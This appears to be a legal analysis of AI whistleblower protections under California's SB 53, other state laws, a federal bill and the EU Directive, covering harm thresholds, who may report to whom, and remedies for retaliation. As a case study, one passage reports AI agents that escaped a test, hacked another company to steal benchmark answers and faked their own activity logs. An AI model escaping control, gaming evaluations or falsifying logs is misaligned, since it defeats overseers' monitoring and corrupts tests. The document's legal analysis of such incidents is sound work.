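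If a model gave someone expert instructions for a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the harm would be large enough for SB 53 but would not count because of how it came about. The weapon would not be one of the four kinds the bill names, a human would have carried out the attack, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. SB 3444 might cover the attack, because its second route to severe harm includes aiding and abetting a crime, but lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that answers a bomber's questions acts with "no meaningful human intervention". Conventional explosives are also missing from the four risks that Kodama and Chen list for signatories of the EU Code: mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Naming specific weapons tells developers what to test for, but it does little to exclude minor cases, because SB 53 already requires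 more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Cyberattacks that a human directs, as in Bullock and Arnold's example, are a more worrying gap. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and LawAI concludes that it excludes human-directed attacks of any scale. LawAI's conclusion may be slightly too broad. Someone who types one instruction and then leaves a model to break into power stations for a week has directed the attack but hardly supervised it, and a court could decide either way. Still, the evaluators in Bullock and Arnold's example couldn't be sure that the law protected a report about the danger itself. The EU Code's category of cyber offence doesn't require that the model act without human oversight.

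In August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that a hack by AI agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The agents had escaped from an internal OpenAI test that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. No injuries were reported.

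The episode didn't qualify as loss of control because that provision requires death or bodily injury. The provision on deception is a closer call. It requires no injury, and the faked logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring, so whether it applies depends on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

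An employee might have been free to report the escape even if the company had no duty to. Evading a developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, so a covered employee who reasonably took the escape as a sign of much worse to come could have reported that danger. But a state that relies on employees' reports will learn of near misses only when someone is willing to risk their career.

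OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will have to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

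### Size and probability

These cases mostly treat the number of victims as known. Before an incident, an employee knows only the range of possible outcomes, some much more likely than others. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

Suppose model A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths in one incident, and model B is almost certain to cause 10 deaths:

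- Model A: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths
- Model B: about 1 × 10 = 10 expected deaths

The two models would cause the same number of deaths on average, but SB 53 treats them very differently. Model A poses a catastrophic risk if the deaths would occur in one of the ways the statute lists and a 1-in-1,000 chance is "material". The statute doesn't set a minimum probability for a material risk. Model B doesn't pose a catastrophic risk, even if the deaths are certain. The same problem affects the engineer who expects 49 deaths. That estimate could mean that exactly 49 people will certainly die, which is below the threshold, or that there is a 49% chance of 100 deaths, which is well above it.

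Model A deserves special attention because a warning from inside the developer could be the only one. Model A would probably cause no deaths, so outsiders might see nothing wrong until the catastrophe, whereas doctors, journalists and lawyers could soon investigate what happened to model B's victims. Small probabilities also add up across an industry. If developers released 1,000 models with model A's risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

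But this reason to protect reports about model A is no reason to exclude reports about model B. The employee who knows about model B probably has better evidence, and ten people will almost certainly die if nobody acts.

### Arguments over high thresholds

Supporters of high thresholds want regulators to concentrate on the worst dangers. According to Tech Newsday, OpenAI defended SB 3444 by saying that such laws "focus on what matters most". An office that had to examine every report of an injury or security breach involving an AI model could easily miss the few serious ones.

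OpenAI argues that frontier safety rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. This aim is reasonable, but it has little to do with the number of casualties that counts as severe harm. SB 53 spares small firms through its tests for computing power and revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. California could have protected reports about a single death at those companies without adding any burden on startups.

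Legal certainty is a better argument for numerical thresholds, at least after an event. Investigators can count 51 casualties, whereas the EU's "serious harm" leaves more to judgement. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act's terms as vague. SB 53's number looks like a compromise, since a California Assembly analysis from July 2025 described the threshold as more than 100 deaths and the final law halved it.

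The number gives much less certainty before an event than after one. Nobody can calculate how many people might die because a new model can help with a pathogen, and LawAI fears that employees who can't tell whether a danger is large enough to meet the threshold will stay silent. The law reduces this problem by requiring only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. No study has measured how many reports the threshold deters, but fear of retaliation already keeps people quiet, and having to estimate a death toll first gives them another reason to wait.

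High thresholds also exclude harm to one person or a small group. That exclusion is easier to defend in a rule about what companies must report to a state office than in a rule about whom they may punish for speaking. New York will soon have roughly this division. The RAISE Act uses a 50-casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, while the state's general whistleblower law, as LawAI reads it, already protects employees in any industry who report a significant danger to even one person.

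## What may be reported, by whom and to whom

A protected disclosure is a report whose subject, author and recipient all qualify for protection under whistleblower law. An engineer with solid evidence of a crime can lose protection by taking it to a journalist. A contractor who takes the same evidence to the right official may have no protection if the law covers only employees. Whistleblower law doesn't prevent an employer from punishing someone for an unprotected report, even if making the report was legal.

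### Leaks, dissent and resignations

Leaking means passing confidential information, usually in secret, to someone with no official power to act on it, such as a reporter. An employee who sends a test result to a newspaper can be leaking it, even though sending the same result to an attorney general can be a protected disclosure.

Internal dissent, or disagreement with a decision inside the company, is a protected disclosure only if a law covers its subject. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could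 prove that her objections were the reason, she would need a law that protected them, and California law usually doesn't protect an objection to a product that is risky but legal.

Some people resign in protest instead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

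These resignations were not protected disclosures. Coxon and Robinson addressed the public, and complaints that a company is irresponsible or has a broken culture don't show an official which rule it broke or which model is dangerous. But someone in Robinson's former job, leading the writing of a developer's safety reports, could easily make a protected disclosure. That person is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. If they had reasonable cause to believe that a report misled the public about catastrophic risk, the law would protect a letter to the attorney general.

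A public resignation can still draw attention that a confidential letter can't. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon left. But people who resign give up their salary and can no longer see what the company does, and a ban on dismissal doesn't help them.

### Dangers that break no law

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private American companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food processing, but none for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of a listed company with AI products, but only if they report fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules. Most employees in AI therefore depend on state law.

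Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important state law because most frontier developers are headquartered in California. It protects employees in every industry who report a violation of any federal, state or local law. It also bans company rules that prevent such reports (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024).

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example of a disclosure that section 1102.5 doesn't cover. A company's safety tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make bioweapons. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect that employee unless the release broke some law.

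The employee might still win a claim for wrongful dismissal, because courts in many states forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that AI employees in California already have significant rights under this doctrine. LawAI says, in effect, that even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will apply it. This is a serious weakness because the employee must decide whether to speak long before any court rules.

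SB 53 narrows the gap in two ways. It lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. It also places new legal duties on large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risk, and must report critical safety incidents on time. A developer that ignores its own framework or hides an incident breaks state law, so, as LawAI points out, any employee in California can report it under section 1102.5. This partly addresses Bommasani and colleagues' concern about companies that release a model in breach of their own safety policy.

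A company's promises therefore also determine how much its employees can safely report. If a developer promises to delay any model that fails a bioweapons test, employees can report the release of such a model as a violation. If it promises only to take the result into account, they have much weaker grounds for reporting the release.

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI quotes very similar language from Illinois. The Illinois law protects any employee who reports an employer's activity that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Neither state requires a minimum number of victims.

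The U.S. Congress is considering a similar national standard. In May 2025 Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill covers two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger that AI poses. The danger must be "substantial and specific" and threaten national security, public health or public safety.

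Ben Gantt, a law student at Harvard, gives an example of how the bill differs from SB 53. Suppose an employee learns that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. Gantt points out that this probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but is a danger to public health, which the bill covers. To report it under the bill, the employee would also have to believe that the company had responded badly to the danger.

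The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act. The Directive has no separate provision for dangers that break no law, but this leaves a smaller gap in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that released the bioweapons model in LawAI's example without adequate safeguards would probably have breached that duty.

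American employees who report a danger that breaks no law face a further problem with trade secrets. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer but, as LawAI notes, only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The federal whistleblower bill doesn't widen this immunity, and it protects only "lawful" acts of reporting. A company could therefore argue that an employee who revealed trade secrets to report such a danger had acted unlawfully, so the bill didn't protect them.

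### Good faith and reasonable cause

Whistleblower laws don't require people to be right, but they differ on what a mistaken person must have believed. "Good faith" means the person honestly believed the report. "Reasonable cause to believe" adds an objective test. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the report in the same circumstances.

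Suppose an engineer misreads a log and reports that a model has copied its own weights to an outside server. If the engineer sincerely believed this, the report was in good faith. It was also reasonable if other engineers would have read the log the same way, but perhaps not if a quick address check would have shown that the server belonged to the company.

Illinois requires only that a report of a danger be made in good faith. Section 1102.5, SB 53, New York's law and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, and the EU Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true.

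SB 53 uses both standards. Large developers must let covered employees use an anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

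Luskin objects that SB 53 departs from normal whistleblower law by requiring more than a good-faith belief. LawAI regards the "reasonable cause" standard as favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. LawAI has the better argument, since section 1102.5 uses the same words. SB 53 is unusual in how much the employee must have reasonable cause to believe, including that the harm could pass the law's high threshold. Luskin also describes the federal bill as requiring only good faith, but its text requires a reasonable belief.

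Forecasts about AI should often meet the reasonable-belief standard. Specialists disagree widely about how likely a given model is to help cause a disaster, so an employee's pessimistic view can be within the range of informed opinion even if many colleagues reject it. The employee's case would be much stronger if it rested on a test result rather than a general worry about where the technology is going.

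### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The most contested words in the federal bill require a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete these words. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" for decades without this condition. Gitau and colleagues argue that the added words force the whistleblower to show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. No federal whistleblower law defines an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what it means. Meanwhile, a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

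LawAI takes a more favourable view of the danger clause, considering it the bill's most important feature because employees could use it without identifying any violation of law. The sponsors may also have chosen the wording deliberately. Their summary in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the subject as "failures to respond to substantial dangers". Every frontier developer knows of some dangers in its models, and a legislator might reasonably want officials to hear only about those a company is neglecting.

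The double burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill also protects reports of conduct the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. An employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. A company that added a weak filter to a dangerous model could not defeat the claim just by pointing to the filter if a reasonable engineer would have thought it useless.

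But the wording causes another problem that reasonable belief doesn't solve. Suppose an engineer discovers a new danger and tells a manager the same afternoon. The bill protects internal reports only if they concern a security vulnerability or an AI violation. On a literal reading this report concerns neither, because the company hasn't had time to respond and so hasn't failed to. A manager could dismiss the engineer for reporting the danger too early. A court might well reject that reading as absurd, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the words about failing to respond. Officials would then receive some reports about dangers that a company was already handling well, which would take some of their time but do little other harm.

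### Who can report

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only if they come from covered employees, meaning those whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. The scope of the term is not yet clear. LawAI suggests that everyone who works on information security might qualify, because critical safety incidents include harm from stolen model weights. A court could instead limit the term to the safety team, or even to team members who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer on a product team who saw a model evade its controls would then have no right under SB 53 to report the danger, and would have only the right under section 1102.5 to report a violation.

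The ambiguity comes partly from how legislators changed the bill. An earlier draft covered ordinary employees, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and LawAI called its coverage close to ideal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Safety staff probably do make better-informed reports on average, as supporters of the narrower version can argue, but that is no reason to let a company punish someone else who has equally good evidence.

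Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers them. LawAI thinks a court might treat a contractor as an employee if they work full-time for one company over a long period. New York's general law and the federal bill expressly cover independent contractors. The federal bill also applies to employers in general, not only AI developers, so a nurse could use it to report a hospital's dangerous use of AI.

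Former staff may still need protection because a company can withhold shares or give a damaging reference. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal bill covers former employees and former contractors, but SB 53 doesn't mention them.

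The EU Directive protects the widest range of people, covering employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. SB 53 has no equivalent protection, which LawAI considers a significant omission in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

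Because finding problems is the job of safety staff, employers sometimes argue that those who raise a concern are only doing their work, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch call reports made as part of the job "duty speech" and want laws to protect them explicitly. Section 1102.5 already does. SB 53's own section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, has no such clause, but a court would have difficulty accepting the employer's argument there, since the section mainly protects people whose work includes dealing with risk.

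### Officials, Congress and the press

Under SB 53, a covered employee who wants to report a catastrophic risk outside the company may go to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority". Luskin notes that the law doesn't specify whether this means California's attorney general or the US attorney general. Luskin and LawAI also doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, so an employee who wrote to a senator could lose protection. The federal bill expressly protects reports to members and committees of Congress, as well as to regulators, law enforcement agencies and the US attorney general.

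In California, companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a catastrophic risk to that office when no law has been broken. If the report concerns a violation of law, section 1102.5 protects the employee, because it covers reports to any government agency. An employee may therefore need legal advice to choose the right office.

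The right office to receive a report may also have little power to act on it. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. SB 53 therefore protects a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, but it doesn't give any official clear power to remove that danger.

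In the EU, whistleblowers can report to national authorities or through the European AI Office's online tool, which was already available in January 2026, several months before the Directive covered breaches of the AI Act. The Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend these deadlines to American legislators, arguing that people mostly stay silent because they expect nothing to happen.

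The Directive also protects people who go public, but Article 15 sets conditions. The person must meet one of these:

1. They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed (usually three months, or six in justified cases).
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
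3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

These conditions resemble the fourth commitment in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, under which companies would tolerate publication after other processes had failed. Even if Coxon had worked in Europe, the Directive would not have protected Coxon's warning automatically. It covers breaches of EU law, so Coxon would have had to connect the risk of extinction to a particular breach.

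None of the American laws discussed here protects a private employee who goes to the press. Ganz and Koch advise against adding such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Yet in the same month both put their names to Gitau and colleagues' proposal, which would add it to the federal bill on conditions much like the EU's. A 2015 Supreme Court ruling is a partial precedent. The Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights, but the statute that protected him doesn't cover employees of private companies.

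LawAI warns that a very broad law could protect someone who published information that helped criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. This is a better reason for caution than the lack of precedent. A law could reduce this danger by protecting only people who publish that a model failed a test without revealing how it failed. The EU's conditions cover when a person may go public but give much less detail about what they may safely reveal.

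### Where the laws stand in December 2026

| Law | Protects reports of lawful dangers? | People covered | Recipients outside the company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Employees | Government and law enforcement agencies | In force |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | Covered employees of frontier developers | Attorney general, federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |
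| New York's general law | Yes | Employees and contractors, current and former | Public bodies | In force |
| Illinois's general law | Yes | Employees | Government and law enforcement agencies | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company has failed to respond appropriately | Employees and contractors, current and former | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Bill only |
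| EU Directive, through the AI Act | Only if the danger also involves a breach | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | National authorities, AI Office; the public on conditions | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

The EU's protection began in August as planned. The US federal bill, however, was introduced and referred to the Senate's health and labour committee on 15 May 2025, and BillTrack50, a website that follows legislation, lists no action on it since.

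Its supporters have since tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The negotiators had worked from the committee's version and the one the House passed in July, so they would probably have had to agree to include an amendment from other senators. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

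### An outside tester's report

Suppose a tester works for an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A large frontier developer gives the organisation early access to a model under a written agreement, without paying it. The tests show that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but the developer states in its published safety report that outside testers found no serious risk. The tester wants to tell an official. The tester's employer might retaliate for fear of losing access to future models, and the developer might retaliate by cutting off that access or warning other companies against the tester.

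In California the subject of the report easily qualifies, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's ban on retaliation protects only a frontier developer's covered employees, and LawAI correctly concludes that it doesn't protect evaluation organisations. However, section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish employees for reporting a violation of law, and its wording doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. The tester's organisation therefore probably couldn't dismiss the tester for writing to California's attorney general, but the developer could still end the organisation's access. An employee of the developer who reported the same false statement would be protected against retaliation by the developer.

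New York's and Illinois's laws would help the tester less, even though they cover a wider range of dangers. Both concern the activities of a person's own employer, and the tester's employer is the testing organisation, which has done nothing wrong. If the developer had hired the tester directly as a freelancer, New York's law would apply.

If Congress passed the federal bill, it would only partly protect the tester. Breaking SB 53 would not count as an AI violation, because the bill covers only breaches of federal law. The tester could instead rely on the danger clause, since publishing a false account of a weapons risk is not an appropriate response to it. But the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the person for their work, so it would stop the testing organisation from retaliating but not the developer. Gitau and colleagues would close this gap by covering anyone to whom a developer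 grants access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

If the developer were a listed company and had also misled its investors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might help. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court extended that law to employees of a listed company's contractors. A court would still have to decide whether an organisation that tests a model without payment is a contractor.

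A tester based in the EU would have the best protection. Misreporting the evaluation could breach the developer's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Directive covers a company's own staff and people who work for its contractors and suppliers, and it treats cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation. The tester could report to a national authority or through the AI Office's tool, and could go public if the authority failed to act in time or the danger was imminent.

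The Directive would probably not apply to a tester in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if the developer sold the model in Europe. Kodama and Chen say it protects employees whose contracts are under EU law. The tester could still use the AI Office's tool, and might benefit from the EU's Code of Practice if the developer had signed it. The Code's promise of no retaliation covers "any person" who learned of a systemic risk through work for the company. That wording appears to include outside testers and doesn't require a breach of the law. But the developer made the promise to the European Commission, and the tester may have no way to enforce it in court.

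## Retaliation and confidentiality agreements

A company that dismisses a whistleblower will almost always give another reason. Even someone who made a protected disclosure may therefore have to prove why the employer acted, and the law may compensate them for only part of their loss. Confidentiality agreements can deter employees from reporting in the first place.

### What an AI company can take away

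The federal AI whistleblower bill bans retaliation through dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment or any other form of discrimination.

Employees dismissed from an AI company often lose much more than a salary. These companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar rights, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. Employees who lose their jobs usually lose whatever has not yet vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because staff normally have to wait for a sale that the company organises. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this gives the company a great deal of leverage. The company could exclude a critic from a sale without dismissing them.

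Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If they lose their jobs, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. The federal bill doesn't mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and to let whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Whistleblowers would have to make a credible showing of retaliation but wouldn't have to win their case first, which matters because few retaliation cases end within 60 days.

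Blacklisting means warning other employers against hiring someone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few phone calls could shut a researcher out of the field, and the researcher might never learn why other companies stopped replying.

### Proving why the employer acted

California's whistleblower laws and the federal bill use much the same test:

1. The employee shows that they made a protected disclosure and that the employer then harmed them.
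2. The employee shows that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision.
3. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

A contributing factor need not be the main reason. Suppose a manager dismisses an engineer partly for missing deadlines and partly for writing to the attorney general. The letter contributed, so the company has to show that the missed deadlines alone would have led to dismissal, perhaps with records of other engineers it dismissed for similar delays. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same test, don't have to show that their employer intended to retaliate.

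Shifting the burden of proof to the employer makes sense because the employer has most of the evidence, including personnel files, managers' messages and records of how it treated other people. An employee who had to disprove every other possible reason for the employer's action would rarely win.

California's SB 497 gives further help to people who report violations of law under section 1102.5. Courts presume that a punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want to add this rule to the federal bill. An employer can avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91. The rule could also encourage self-protective reports like those in the laboratory experiment, but an employer that had already recorded an employee's poor performance should be able to rebut the presumption.

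### The January 2026 dismissal

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 illustrates the test. Beiermeister, the company's vice-president of product policy, had criticised its plans for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister called "absolutely false" (The Currency, *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*).

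Her objection to adult content may not have been a protected disclosure, since such content can be legal, but her concerns about child safety are more likely to qualify. Section 1102.5 would protect her report if she told a manager that the product would break a law protecting minors and had reasonable cause to believe it.

Beiermeister could then probably show that the report had contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, and California would presume retaliation if the gap was no more than 90 days. The case would then depend on OpenAI's evidence. The company would have a strong defence if the colleague had complained before Beiermeister objected to the launch and OpenAI had dismissed other executives for similar conduct. Its defence would be much weaker if it had begun investigating her just after she objected, or had only warned other executives for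 similar conduct.

A court would ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed her over the accusation if she had never objected to the product. She could win even if she had done something wrong, as long as OpenAI would normally have punished it less severely. If the accusation was mistaken, OpenAI could still win provided that it honestly believed the accusation and would have acted on it anyway. Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts without the company's records.

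### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

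OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

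The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answers each allegation. They write that Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on the investigation while it was still developing them, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also write that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Korbak has said publicly that OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, and that the reason was Korbak's communication with METR. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

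Talking to an outside safety organisation does not in itself give someone a right to sue. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. But if any of the three had also reported a violation of law to a manager, section 1102.5 would protect that internal report. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed a colleague who used the same Signal settings, or handled an executive's email the same way, but had never raised a concern.

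Evidence of whether the company's rules were already in place would be important in such a case. OpenAI says that the researchers acted outside "established company procedures", while the researchers say that some of the relevant policies did not exist yet. A company would have difficulty proving that it always dismisses people for breaking a rule if it had not finished writing that rule.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this a reason to dismiss them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin reports that they requested answers by 13 November. According to their letter, two other employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company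 was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a similar dispute in California, where a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok. Section 1102.5 may help the engineer because the concerns included discriminatory bias, and discrimination is often illegal.

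### What a successful claim brings

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. SB 53 kept this limit but set a limit of $1 million for other violations. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. LawAI reasonably concludes that the fine won't deter such a company.

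In addition to the fine, California law allows a whistleblower to sue for damages, and a court can order temporary relief while the case continues. Such an order could keep an employee in their job, which would protect their income and visa and let their shares keep vesting.

Under the federal bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises legislation, the whistleblower could ask for a jury. The time limit would be six years from the violation or three years from its discovery, whichever was later, with a maximum of ten years.

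Under the House version of the bill, as copied on congress.wiki, an employee who wins a retaliation case would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. Back pay is what the employee would have earned between losing the job and winning the case, so the value of doubling it depends heavily on whether pay includes shares.

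Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data putting the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in shares. Suppose an engineer with similar pay has a $250,000 salary and a $1.24 million share grant, a quarter of which vests each year. The company dismisses the engineer after one year, and the engineer has no other work during the two years the case takes. The table compares the results if the share price has stayed the same since hiring and if it had tripled by the dismissal.

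| | Same share price | Tripled share price |
|---|---|---|
| Lost salary, two years | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Lost unvested shares | $930,000 | $2,790,000 |
| Total loss | $1,430,000 | $3,290,000 |
| Double back pay on salary alone | $1,000,000 (70% of the loss) | $1,000,000 (30% of the loss) |
| Double back pay including shares due to vest during the case | $2,240,000 | $4,720,000 |

At a fast-growing company, doubling back pay based on salary alone would therefore leave most of the loss uncompensated. It could cover even less if the engineer soon found another job, because courts usually deduct new earnings from back pay, leaving little to double. The engineer would still have lost the old shares and the growth in their value. Including the shares in back pay before doubling it would more than cover the loss in either case.

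The federal bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues think it probably allows whistleblowers to recover them, either as back pay or as compensatory damages. But courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options were not wages. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill, so that whistleblowers wouldn't have to risk millions of dollars to find out.

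Getting the job back may also be worth less than it appears, because managers can leave a reinstated researcher out of meetings and sensitive projects without obviously breaching the reinstatement order. Some whistleblowers will reasonably prefer money and a new employer.

These payments may be too small to deter a very large company. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a company might spend on shares for its staff in a year. They propose adding a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also let courts imprison individuals who deliberately retaliate, usually for up to one year, but for up to five if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial danger to the public.

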